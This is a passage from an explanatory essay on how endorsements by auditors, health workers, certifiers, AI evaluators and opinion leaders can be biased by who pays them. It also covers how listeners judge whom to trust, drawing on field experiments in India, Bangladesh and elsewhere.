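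Even if we knew exactly how much payments increase prescribing, we still wouldn't know whether the extra prescriptions were mistakes. A doctor can learn something true at a drug company's dinner, and patients with severe pain sometimes need opioids. To find out whether money makes endorsers less accurate, researchers have to vary who pays them and check their endorsements against the truth.

### An experiment on who pays the auditor

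Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly report by a certified auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. Rules against cheating already limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same factory and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that auditors were not taking all the measurements.

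The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system. For those factories, they chose each auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones, with 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half and as little as 35,000 for the rest.

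At factories under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of readings for airborne particles from boilers were over the legal limit, but in repeat measurements 59 percent were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a factory complying. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, and the factories responded by polluting less.

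These figures allow a rough estimate of h/f, if a reading within the limit counts as an endorsement. Under the old system, about 44 percent of the repeated readings were over the limit. Assuming that auditors never failed a factory that should have passed, they passed about 65 percent of the readings that should have failed, so the ratio was about 1.5. Under the new system, they passed about 14 percent of such readings, and the ratio was about 7.

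The auditors had not become more skilled. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution when the factory wasn't paying it. Duflo and colleagues can't tell which part of the reform had the largest effect, because they introduced the parts together. They argue that each part depended on the others. Without repeat measurements, a factory could still have bribed its assigned auditor. If factories had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have gained from a reputation for leniency.

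A reform like this helps when the endorser can find out the truth but has a reason not to report it. The Kano health workers, who followed good and bad AI advice almost equally often, lacked patient history and a physician's training. Paying them for accuracy might have made them look things up more, but it could not have given them either.

### Paying for what the listener learns

Another approach is to pay the intermediary according to what the listener ends up knowing. In 1980 BRAC, a large Bangladeshi development organisation, set out to teach every mother in the country to treat diarrhoea with a drink of water, salt and raw sugar that replaces lost fluid. *Using Oral Rehydration Therapy (ORT) in the Community* (Cash, 2021) describes how BRAC paid the village women who did the teaching. They went from house to house, saw up to ten mothers a day, taught each one seven points and had her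 make the drink.

BRAC's workers received no fixed salary. A supervisor chose a random 10 percent of the mothers on each worker's list, and a monitor who had no contact with the worker visited them. BRAC then paid the worker for all the mothers on her list based on the results of these visits.

| What the mother could do | Pay per mother |
|---|---|
| Make the drink and recall 6–7 points | 4 taka |
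| Make the drink and recall 4–5 points | 2 taka |
| Make the drink and recall 2–3 points | 1 taka |
| Not make the drink | Nothing |

Under this scheme, workers earned four times as much for a mother who learned well as for one who had barely learned the recipe, whereas pay per visit would have rewarded hurrying. Workers began suggesting better ways to teach. Over ten years the programme reached 12 million households. Cash reports that over 90 percent of mothers knew of the drink and could prepare it, and that about 70 percent still reported knowing and using it 15 years later. We don't know how much the pay scheme contributed to this success, because there was no comparison group of workers on ordinary salaries. Radio, schools and talks with men at village markets also spread the message.

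According to BRAC USA's *DNA at work*, some monitors misreported home visits, so BRAC told them to write down the name of the youngest child in each home. Some workers didn't believe the drink worked, so BRAC brought in doctors to explain the science.

Those doubters show that the scheme rewarded only accurate teaching of the recipe. The same payments would have spread a useless drink just as efficiently. BRAC could safely pay for learning because researchers in Dhaka had already tested the mixture on patients and found it worked about as well as the standard solution.

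A health programme that had already measured a chatbot's error rates could use the same idea. It could pay health workers according to whether mothers could later say what the chatbot did badly, such as understanding spoken questions. Paying them for each mother who signed up would reward them for playing down those weaknesses.

### Who buys an endorsement

The product's maker can also gain from an endorsement, and decides whether to seek one. Edelman's study of website seals is partly about this choice. It found that sites with TRUSTe's seal failed safety tests more than twice as often as sites without it. He describes the problem as adverse selection, in which a market attracts the wrong participants because one side knows something the other doesn't. For example, people who expect to be ill are the most eager to buy health insurance.

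Suppose 10 percent of honest sites apply for a seal, and 30 percent of dishonest ones, which have more to gain from it. The certifying body is clearly trying to screen them, since it rejects 12 percent of the honest applicants and half of the dishonest ones. It still certifies 8.8 percent of all honest sites and 15 percent of all dishonest ones, so h/f is about 0.6 and a visitor should trust a site less for having the seal.

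Edelman also found that the seal became a less reliable sign of safety over time. None of the 28 sites that had it in January 1998 failed his safety tests, compared with 1.6 percent of the 430 that had it in May 1999 and 3.4 percent of the 1,554 in January 2006. The trend is approximate because he had no record of how sites used to behave and judged them all by their later conduct. His explanation is that the first members were good enough to give the seal a good reputation, and worse sites then paid to share it while users were slow to notice.

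TRUSTe had little financial reason to turn away dishonest sites. It charged members up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from a site it refused. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints about its members and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In reply to the study, TRUSTe said that every site had to change its policies, practices or pages before it could be certified. That suggests TRUSTe did real work on the applications, but a dishonest site can rewrite its privacy policy as easily as an honest one.

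BBBOnLine, the rival that checked applicants more closely, had a long queue. It had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote, and it later stopped accepting new applicants for its privacy seal. Strict certifiers can lose business to lenient ones, as strict auditors could in Gujarat.

The maker of a good product also has a reason to pay for praise, because customers who try the product will come back, so paying for praise doesn't prove that a product is bad. This reasoning works for restaurants, where customers can judge the food, but it is much weaker for medical advice, since most patients recover whether or not the advice was right.

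### People who vouch for AI

A video creator paid by an AI company to demonstrate its chatbot is in much the same position as the hired pain specialists. The company can choose creators who already like the product, and a creator who hopes for another contract has a reason to cut the failed attempts. Her followers may be right that she is sincere, but as with the specialists, her sincerity is weak evidence that the chatbot is trustworthy.

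Employers can produce endorsements without paying for praise. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Lütke didn't tell anyone to praise a tool, but if people use one partly because their reviews depend on it, a colleague who sees them using it learns little about whether it works. Health workers can face the same pressure. An ASHA who saw the state health ministry named in ASHABot's welcome messages could reasonably think that the government, which pays her, wanted her to use it.

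Organisations that test AI models for the public have a subtler problem, because they often need the developer's cooperation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. When it reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, METR disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. It added that its other published reports had not required such approval.

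Refusing fees removes the incentive that TRUSTe had, but the developer can still give or withhold access next time. Readers also can't tell whether the review changed anything substantive. In METR's favour, readers know about the review only because METR told them.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, was slower to disclose OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems Epoch had created for testing AI models. In January 2025 it explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from revealing this role until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, and that it should have pushed harder to be open. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not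 to train models on the problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to a set of 50 problems.

The withheld solutions are a better safeguard than the verbal promise because they make a test possible. If a model did much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on equally hard ones whose solutions were withheld, outsiders would have grounds for suspicion. The repeat measurements in Gujarat were a similar check, although an independent body took those.

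Neither organisation had the rest of the Gujarat system, in which factories could not choose their auditors and a central fund paid for the audits. Governments or a group of developers could set up something similar for AI, with evaluators assigned at random. This would be harder than auditing factories. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, so there might be only two or three available to assign, and developers would have to let evaluators they had not chosen access their models.

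### Whether disclosure is enough

Disclosing a conflict of interest, the usual remedy, at best helps the listener discount the endorsement correctly. A listener who knows that the strict health worker says what her employer wants half the time can set her own confidence at 0.70, instead of the 0.87 that an always honest recommendation would justify. But the listener still doesn't know which recommendations were honest, so she lacks the information that would justify 0.87.

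Gujarat's regulator was in this position. Everyone knew that factories paid their own auditors, and the regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review. Its distrust was justified but didn't help it find the factories that broke the limits. It got useful reports only when the payments to auditors changed.

Disclosing an intermediary's conflicts of interest may not even lead people to discount the endorsement by the right amount. *Possession* describes a psychiatrist who told a conference, with apparent pride, that he had advised the maker of every compound developed for depression or bipolar disorder in the past decade. A medical researcher said that colleagues who see a long list of such ties tend to think, "I wish I were like him," so they treat the list partly as a mark of status. Gac and colleagues describe an article on a Janssen-funded website that disclosed the company's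 payment to its author and also told doctors that concerns about addiction were often overestimated.

The United States began recording drug companies' payments to doctors in 2013 and first published the record in September 2014. *Bias amplification in the g-computation algorithm for time-varying treatments* covers payments from 2016 and 2017, when the record was already public, and the paid doctors still prescribed more opioids. Publication may still have helped, since payments might have been larger or done more harm without it. It also gave researchers the data they needed to study the problem, which is a good argument for disclosure even if patients never read the record.

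Companies usually disclose the payment, which is only part of what a listener needs to know. Even if the ten pain specialists had declared every dollar, a doctor in the audience would not have known whether the company picked them from 90 specialists who approved of the drug or from 20. An AI company that pays for demonstrations could publish how many people tried the product first, how it chose them, and what the ones it didn't hire thought of the product.

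## How listeners choose whom to believe

A mother who hears Mani Devi recommend a chatbot usually can't find out how many bad systems Mani Devi would also recommend, or who wants her to recommend this one. The mother can see how much Mani Devi seems to know, how she treats people and whether the neighbours agree with her. Some of these cues are correlated with good judgement of AI systems, but others are almost unrelated to it.

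### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone who knows little about a subject can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the opinions of people and credentialing bodies qualified to assess them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

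Suppose Mani Devi recommends a chatbot and a nurse at the clinic warns against it. The mother can listen to their arguments, but she can't check the medical claims in them. Goldman thought a novice could still learn something from how experts argue, for example if one answers every objection and the other avoids answering. But Mani Devi and the nurse will probably never debate in front of her, and a quick, confident speaker can win an argument while being wrong.

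Agreement is easier to observe. If three health workers like the chatbot and only the nurse distrusts it, the mother may side with the majority. Goldman warned against just counting how many people agree, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Their agreement is no further evidence that he is right, because they would have agreed with him either way. If two of the three health workers like the chatbot only because the third does, the mother has heard one independent favourable opinion.

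The nurse's diploma is evidence that she knows medicine, which should help her recognise a wrong answer, although the health workers in Kano also had diplomas and followed bad AI advice almost as often as good advice. Neither the nurse nor Mani Devi has a qualification in judging chatbots. As for interests, the mother may know that the government pays Mani Devi, but she probably doesn't know whether Mani Devi's supervisors expect her to use the chatbot.

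Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can still see whether it happens when predicted. A mother can likewise check some of what Mani Devi tells her, such as when the vaccination team will come. She can't see whether a child who recovered had needed the antibiotic, and Mani Devi has probably never recommended another chatbot. So the mother may have years of evidence about much of Mani Devi's work but none about how well she judges AI systems.

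### What people trust in a health worker

In *Measuring client trust in community health workers*, Sripad, McClair and colleagues (2021) developed a questionnaire and gave it to 1,939 people in Bangladesh, Haiti and Kenya who had recently seen one of these workers. They kept ten of the 15 original questions, which fell into two groups of five based on which answers tended to go together. They named one group health care competence and the other respectful communication, which includes listening well and having the client's interests at heart.

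Few of the competence questions are about medical knowledge. Two are about how often the worker seemed to know as much as she should and how often she told clients everything they needed to know. The other three are about whether she took enough time, kept their conversations private and was committed to good care. None is about whether her advice was right, which most clients couldn't have judged. In Haiti, 89 percent said the worker knew as much as she should "all of the time", compared with 70 percent in Bangladesh and 50 percent in Kenya. The Zambian workers who gave a third of their antibiotics to children without fast breathing might have scored just as well.

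Clients who found a worker respectful also tended to find her competent. The correlation between the two scores was 0.70 in Bangladesh, 0.79 in Haiti and 0.85 in Kenya. In Kenya, the survey's ten questions may all measure the same thing. Kinder workers may also have known more, or clients may have inferred knowledge from kindness. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't separately measure what the workers knew.

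Studies differ on which side of trust matters more. *Factors Influencing Community Members' Perception of Primary Health Care Services* (Ahmed, Dahal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies, 25 of them from Africa, of how rural people see community health workers. Seven studies found that the worker's competence affected people's views, and seven found that confidentiality did. Eight found that it mattered whether the worker came from the same community, and six found that familiarity with her mattered. These counts show how often researchers reported each factor, but they don't measure how strongly it affected people's views.

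Some of the signs people used to judge quality in these studies are unreliable. Patients in Myanmar often thought injections were better treatment than tablets, and villagers in Tanzania called community health workers (CHWs) who carried medicines "street doctors". But people in Uganda thought less of CHWs who had misdiagnosed someone, so they did notice some errors.

In South Africa's KwaZulu-Natal province, people's main worry was whether a community health worker (CHW) could keep a secret. For *Trust of community health workers* (2017), Grant, Wilford and colleagues held 19 group discussions there with 143 mothers, grandmothers, men, nurses and CHWs. More than a third of pregnant women at the province's public clinics had HIV, and most community members thought CHWs would gossip. Some people went to clinics in other areas so that the local CHW wouldn't see them. But one CHW said that clients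 trusted her once they saw that she was knowledgeable.

People have good reason to tell a health worker about an HIV test if she is known for keeping secrets. That reputation is little evidence that she can recognise a chatbot's wrong answer about HIV drugs, though she may be more likely than others to wonder who can read what people type into it.

Grant and colleagues also found that nurses could damage a CHW's standing. Some CHWs complained that clinic staff rejected their referrals and accused them, in front of patients, of thinking they were doctors. A nurse's opinion of a CHW is the third kind of evidence on Goldman's list, an assessment by somebody better qualified. It is good evidence if the nurse has seen the CHW make mistakes, but not if she looks down on all CHWs, and the patient may not be able to tell which reason is behind her opinion.

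### Choosing an AI system when its accuracy is known

People care about accuracy when they know it. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of possible clinic visits and chose one from each pair. The visits varied at random in features such as the AI's accuracy and whether a clinician was present. This method, a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature affects people's choices without asking them what they think is important.

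| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
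| AI trained on data representative of the US population | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certificate from the Mayo Clinic, a famous hospital | No certificate | 11.1 |
| Certificate from the local hospital | No certificate | 7.8 |

Accuracy had the largest effect, partly because the comparison was with an AI worse than a general practitioner, which few people would want. Going from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist added 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 points for having a clinician present. People choosing between two reasonably good systems might well pick the less accurate one if only that one came with a clinician.

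More importantly, the researchers told respondents how accurate the AI was. Bracic and colleagues acknowledge that real patients rarely get this information. Without it, a patient has to guess the AI's accuracy from the clinician's presence or from a certificate. The experiment therefore shows that people would use good information about accuracy, but not that they can find or recognise it.

The respondents gave the least weight to the local hospital's certificate, although only a local test can show how well an AI works with that hospital's patients and equipment. This may have been reasonable, since a small hospital is less able to test an AI properly than the FDA or the Mayo Clinic. But national approval can't show that a system will work equally well everywhere, just as the malaria rate in the Zambian valley was no guide to fevers on the plateau.

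In a smaller experiment, reported in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 American patients pairs of labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. An endorsement from medical experts made people 7.3 percentage points more likely to trust a device. A statement that their own health care provider had verified its results raised trust by 15.5 points, close to the 16.6-point effect of high accuracy compared with low. It is sensible to prefer a check on one's own result to general praise if the provider can spot the device's mistakes, but the label did not include information about whether the provider could.

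External validation raised trust by only 2.8 points, although it is one of the most useful facts on the label. It means that someone has tested a system on patients from outside the group its developers used, which helps show whether its accuracy will hold up elsewhere. High accuracy raised trust by 22 points among people who were good at reading health information and by 11 points among those who were not. Most participants (78 percent) had at least a bachelor's degree, so accuracy figures would probably matter less to the general public.

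### Judging an AI by its answers

A listener could judge the AI's answers directly instead of relying on an intermediary. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) tested how well this works. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, a much older model than today's, answer them too. Based on ratings from four doctors, they classed 56 percent of GPT-3's answers as high in accuracy and 44 percent as low.

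In one experiment, 96 members of the public read answers from doctors and AI without knowing who had written them. They judged 95 percent of the accurate AI answers valid, 87 percent of the less accurate AI answers, and 81 percent of the doctors' answers. If we treat each "valid" as an endorsement, their h/f was about 1.09, close to the 1.06 of the lenient health worker who recommended nearly everything. They were about as willing to follow the less accurate AI answers as the accurate ones. In another experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, as expected by chance.

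The contrast between good and bad answers was probably weaker than the labels "high" and "low" suggest. An answer counted as low in accuracy if most of the four doctors rated it "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The doctors also knew that an AI had written them. In a later comparison, doctors who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower than the human ones, while doctors who didn't know it saw no significant difference. Some of GPT-3's answers may therefore have been rated too low.

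Shekar and colleagues then showed 100 people answers labelled at random as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. People trusted accurate AI answers more if they thought a doctor had given them. The label had no clear effect on their trust in the less accurate answers. This could mean that crediting a doctor only helps an answer that is already convincing, but with only about 33 people for each label, the difference may be due to chance.

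Whether advice sounds right can matter as much as who gives it. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults advice attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the human nurse's advice the most credible. They also rated advice as less credible when it was accurate but surprising, such as eating full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates to lower cholesterol. This effect was about as large as the effect of the source, or larger.

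The gap was wider for a patient with chest pain, where the surprising advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Doubting this advice could be prudent, since an unnecessary trip to hospital does less harm than an untreated heart attack. In general, though, people who trust only what sounds right will accept advice that confirms what they believe and reject advice that corrects it. The Salumbar worker, for example, kept giving iron tablets at night after ASHABot contradicted her.

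Landrum and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of medicine rated the human nurse as less competent, and the AI nurse as more competent, than other people did. These people may turn to a chatbot because a doctor warned against it, whatever the doctor's reasons.

### Doctors who say they use AI

A doctor who vouches for an AI system risks her own reputation. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people the same medical advice but varied its stated source. People who were told it came from an AI, or from a doctor working with one, thought it less reliable and less empathetic than people who were told it came from a doctor alone. They were also less willing to follow it.

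Doctors can lose trust just by mentioning that they use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. On a five-point scale, people rated a doctor's trustworthiness at 3.88 if the advertisement didn't mention AI, 3.66 if it said the doctor used AI for administration, and 3.62 if it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis. Their willingness to make an appointment was 3.61, 3.32 and 3.16, respectively.

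These effects are small, but they seem to have little to do with medical risk. An AI that handles paperwork is much less likely to harm a patient than one that suggests diagnoses, yet the ratings for the two uses did not differ significantly. In the Kenyan trial, patients whose clinicians had AI did about as well as the others. If patients avoid doctors who mention AI, doctors will have a reason not to mention it, and patients will lose the chance to ask how their doctors check its advice.

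An advertisement for an unknown doctor is a harsh test, however. In focus groups reported in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, patients mostly said they would think no less of their own doctor for using AI, and some said they would think more of a doctor who kept up with new technology. Those who had known their doctor for a long time trusted the doctor whatever tools the doctor used. Experiments cited in *From Assistance to Autonomy* also found that people accept AI more readily when a doctor endorses and explains it.

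Like the mother who relies on Mani Devi, these patients might not notice if the doctor switched to a worse tool.

People respond to at least one sign that a doctor is using AI carefully. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked Germans to imagine visits to an eye doctor. In their first experiment, with 489 people, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.37 out of 7 if the AI only highlighted features in an image and 5.00 if it also suggested a diagnosis. In a second experiment, with 570 people, the same difference appeared when the doctor looked at the image and the AI's output together, but not when the doctor examined the image first and formed an independent opinion.

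These participants were responding to something that affects accuracy. Judging first helps people resist wrong AI advice, though it wasn't enough in Kano. A patient can usefully ask, "Did you look at it yourself before the computer did?", but can't be sure from the answer whether the doctor can catch the AI's mistakes.

### Advice in a friend's voice

People often prefer advice from someone like themselves. Surveys by the public relations firm Edelman found that people trusted "someone like me" about twice as much as a chief executive on AI. This may be reasonable as a judgement about motives, because a chief executive may have an AI product to sell, but it doesn't show that "someone like me" knows more about AI.

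Wadhwa et al. studied the effect of a familiar voice on 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan who had never used a language model chatbot. They made pictures of four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same health information in different voices. One was neutral, one described what most ASHAs in the area did, and one told a story about a particular ASHA, such as "Radhika". The fourth cited health department guidelines and displayed the department's emblem.

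Each worker first compared the chatbots in pairs and chose the one she preferred. She then read four answers, some right and some deliberately wrong, and decided whether she would follow each. The workers' training gave a clear answer to some questions, such as when to give a vaccine. Others were harder in practice, such as what to do when a woman wants to give birth in hospital and her family objects. The table combines both kinds of question, using counts calculated from the percentages in Wadhwa et al.

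| Chatbot's voice | Comparisons won | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 of 61 | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) | 1.5 |
| What most local ASHAs do | 36 of 61 | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) | 1.2 |
| Story about one ASHA | 53 of 61 | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) | 0.9 |
| Health department | 11 of 61 | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 11 |

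The workers liked the storytelling chatbot best and followed almost everything it told them, including 34 of its 36 wrong answers. They liked the health department's chatbot least, but were about 11 times as likely to follow its right answers as its wrong ones. If the makers of a health chatbot chose the voice workers preferred, they would pick the one that made errors hardest to catch.

Workers said the official tone made them slow down and compare the answer with what they knew. The stories felt like a colleague agreeing with them. One worker who was unsure of an answer said of the ASHA in the story, "She knows what happens in our kind of village, so I trusted it." Earlier, the same worker had said she was new to the job and didn't know the other ASHAs in her area, so departmental guidelines were easier to go by. She seems to have known she had little reason to rely on these colleagues,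 but relied on one anyway when she didn't know the answer.

Part of the difference may come from what the workers could check. ASHAs learn the health department's guidelines in training, so they can recognise a false statement about them. In the hospital birth example, the wrong official answer was that, under the guidelines, ASHAs should not insist if the family refuses. The wrong story was that a local ASHA had stopped trying to persuade a family. A worker could believe this had happened, and perhaps had seen it happen herself, even though it wasn't the right thing to do.

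The official voice might also have a different effect in a real chatbot. The Salumbar worker who believed that whatever the government says is correct took the government's name as a reason to trust ASHABot, not as a reason to check it. Wadhwa et al. used still pictures, and a worker who sees the emblem every day might stop slowing down when it appears. Although each percentage comes from only 25 to 39 answers, the gap between 8 and 94 percent is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be much larger or smaller in everyday use.

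### The case for trusting people we know

Wadhwa et al. call this behaviour overreliance, but they also object that the workers may have been applying their habit of trusting peers to a system that imitated one. The workers had good reasons for that habit. One explained that her supervisor was often a few kilometres away, so she usually called another ASHA first. When another asked her supervisor how to fix a typing error, he scolded her in front of 15 colleagues, and she stopped asking him about her mistakes.

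Closeness can also give a person knowledge that outsiders lack. An ASHA with 20 years' experience recalled a Muslim woman who hesitated to have a COVID vaccine because of rumours that Hindu nurses were adding something to it that caused infertility. The training handbook did not cover this, and the ASHA wanted to ask a colleague who understood relations between the communities. Some mothers in KwaZulu-Natal preferred a CHW from their own community because she would know how people there lived.

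A village health worker can use her local knowledge to tell whether a chatbot understands how people there speak, whether families can afford the foods it recommends and whether they would accept its advice. On these questions, a mother may do better to believe her over a doctor in the capital. Local knowledge is much less help in judging whether a dose is correct.

Accountability is another argument for trusting people nearby. A worker who lives among the people she advises can't escape the consequences of her mistakes as easily as a stranger can. A nurse in KwaZulu-Natal said that residents might sue community health workers who broke a confidence, chase them away or beat them up, so workers there have a lot to lose by gossiping.

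But neighbours can only hold a health worker responsible for mistakes they discover. They will probably hear if she reveals a secret. If she praises a chatbot that gives wrong answers 10 percent of the time, most patients will recover anyway, and nobody will connect those who don't with her recommendation. Neighbours may also blame her when a child gets worse after good advice. She would then have a reason to avoid recommending even a reliable chatbot that she had judged carefully.

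The best argument for relying on someone familiar is that a family may know how that person behaves when unsure. If Mani Devi has sometimes said "I don't know" and sent them to the clinic, they have evidence that she endorses things only when she has good grounds. That habit could carry over to chatbots even if she has never recommended one, which would lower f, the share of unreliable systems she endorses.

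Suppose a mother initially thinks Mani Devi is equally likely to be the strict health worker or the lenient one described earlier. As calculated there, Mani Devi's recommendation should raise the probability that a chatbot is reliable from 0.60 to about 0.72. Now suppose strict workers admit ignorance on half of the hard questions they are asked, and lenient workers on a tenth. If the mother has asked two such questions and Mani Devi admitted ignorance both times, the odds that Mani Devi is strict rise to 25 to 1, provided the two occasions are independent. Her recommendation should then raise the probability that the chatbot is reliable to about 0.86, nearly as high as if the mother were certain Mani Devi was strict.

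The rates are invented, and a worker who is modest about medicine could still be too impressed by technology. But the mother can also ask Mani Devi how she has checked the chatbot and what it gets wrong. A worker who replies that it mishears spoken questions has evidently compared some of its answers with what she asked. One who replies that it never makes mistakes may not have noticed any, like the workers in Kano who reported errors in only 0.5 percent of encounters. The ASHA who trusted Radhika's story could not question Radhika the way a mother can question a neighbour.

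## How opinion leaders and networks multiply a judgement

When a mother asks Mani Devi about a chatbot, the answers affect one family. If Mani Devi is an opinion leader among the local health workers, her view may decide whether dozens of them use the chatbot, and each of them advises about a thousand villagers. Her good and bad endorsements then reach many more people, though her judgement is no better than before.

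### How far colleagues follow an opinion leader

*Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) is a Cochrane review of 24 randomised trials involving more than 3,000 health professionals, mostly doctors in North America. In 14 of the trials, researchers identified opinion leaders by asking staff which colleagues they considered knowledgeable, humane and influential as teachers. Most leaders then taught their colleagues in person. In three trials, the leaders only put their names to evidence summaries faxed to doctors.

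In the 18 trials with comparable results, opinion leaders raised the rate at which professionals followed the recommended practice by a median of 10.8 percentage points. The middle half of the results ran from 3.5 to 14.6 points, and the reviewers had moderate confidence in them. According to *Gathering opinion leader data for a tailored implementation intervention in secondary healthcare*, results in an earlier version of the review ranged from a 15 percent fall to a 72 percent rise.

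Most of the trials combined opinion leaders with reminders, workshops or feedback. When both groups of professionals got the same extras but only one had a leader, the median gain was 7.1 points. It is unclear whether patients benefited. In a trial in Argentina and Uruguay, heavy bleeding after childbirth became 45 percent less common, but most of the other trials that measured patients' health found little or no difference. *‘It depends’*, an overview of 86 reviews, found that few trials described what the leaders did, so nobody can tell why some were much more effective than others.

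In every trial, the leaders promoted a practice already supported by good evidence, such as giving the drug oxytocin to prevent bleeding after birth. The review therefore measures how far colleagues follow a leader whose message is sound, but not how often leaders choose sound messages themselves. If a leader were equally persuasive about a useless treatment, about 11 more patients in every 100 would receive it. Opioid manufacturers relied on the same influence to sell their drugs.

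### Gossips and trusted people

Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, looked for a cheap way to find people with wide reach. In 213 villages in Karnataka, in southern India, they told three or five households about a raffle. Anyone who rang a free number would win cash or a mobile phone, and extra callers didn't reduce anybody's chances, so no one had a reason to keep quiet. The researchers chose the households at random in a third of the villages and chose respected elders in another third. In the rest they chose "gossips", people whom other villagers had named as good at spreading news.

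An average of 11.7 households called from each gossip village, 8.1 from each random village and 6.9 from each elders' village. The difference between the gossip and random villages could be due to chance. But some of the random households were gossips, so the researchers also compared villages where at least one gossip had heard about the raffle with villages where none had. J-PAL's *Using Social Networks to Spread Word-of-Mouth Information Campaigns in Rural India* gives averages of 9.6 and 5.8 calls, a 65 percent difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. These figures leave out one village with 106 calls, where a gossip had put up posters.

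The second experiment, reported in *Evaluating the impact of interventions to improve full immunisation rates in Haryana* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2020), was about vaccination. For a year, six people in each of 521 villages in Haryana, in northern India, received messages to pass on about monthly immunisation camps. Where the six were gossips, about 23 children got a vaccine at each camp, compared with 18 where the researchers had picked the six at random. That is a 27 percent increase, although the paper's abstract gives 22 percent. The method was also cheap, at about $5 for each additional fully immunised child.

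In other Haryana villages, the researchers asked villagers to name people they trusted, or people who were both trusted and good at spreading news. Trusted people brought in 1.8 more children per camp than random people did, trusted gossips 2.4 more, and ordinary gossips 4.9 more. The experiment was too small to distinguish either trusted group from the random people or the ordinary gossips. Asking for trusted people therefore had no clear benefit, even for a decision about a child's health, though the experiment doesn't show that trust is useless.

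Neither kind of nomination is much evidence of a person's judgement. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that villagers know who the gossips are because they notice how often news that reaches them started with a particular person. In their mathematical model, a villager who just keeps count will eventually rank everyone correctly by reach, without knowing who talks to whom. The count is the same whether or not the news was true. The question about trust asked whose advice many people believe and follow, not whose advice has turned out to be right.

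The gossips in Haryana didn't need good judgement, because the camp dates were correct. If a company asked them to recommend its chatbot, they would probably spread the recommendation just as widely whether or not the chatbot worked. People who choose intermediaries for their reach need another way to make sure the message is true.

Repetition seems to be part of the gossips' advantage. In some villages the project also texted an average of 34 or 68 families directly to remind them of their own child's next vaccine, but this had no clear effect on attendance. Banerjee and colleagues infer that people often need to hear about something several times from others before they act. But when a mother hears five neighbours praise a chatbot, they may all be repeating one gossip's opinion.

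### How one opinion can outweigh a thousand

The statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of how opinions spread in 1974. Each person has an estimate of some quantity, such as the percentage of questions a chatbot answers correctly. In each round of conversation, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and other people's:

new estimate of person i = sum over everyone j of (weight i gives j × j's current estimate)

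Each person's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, the estimates normally converge on a single number. This consensus is a weighted average of the estimates people started with (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*). A person's weight in this average measures their long-run influence.

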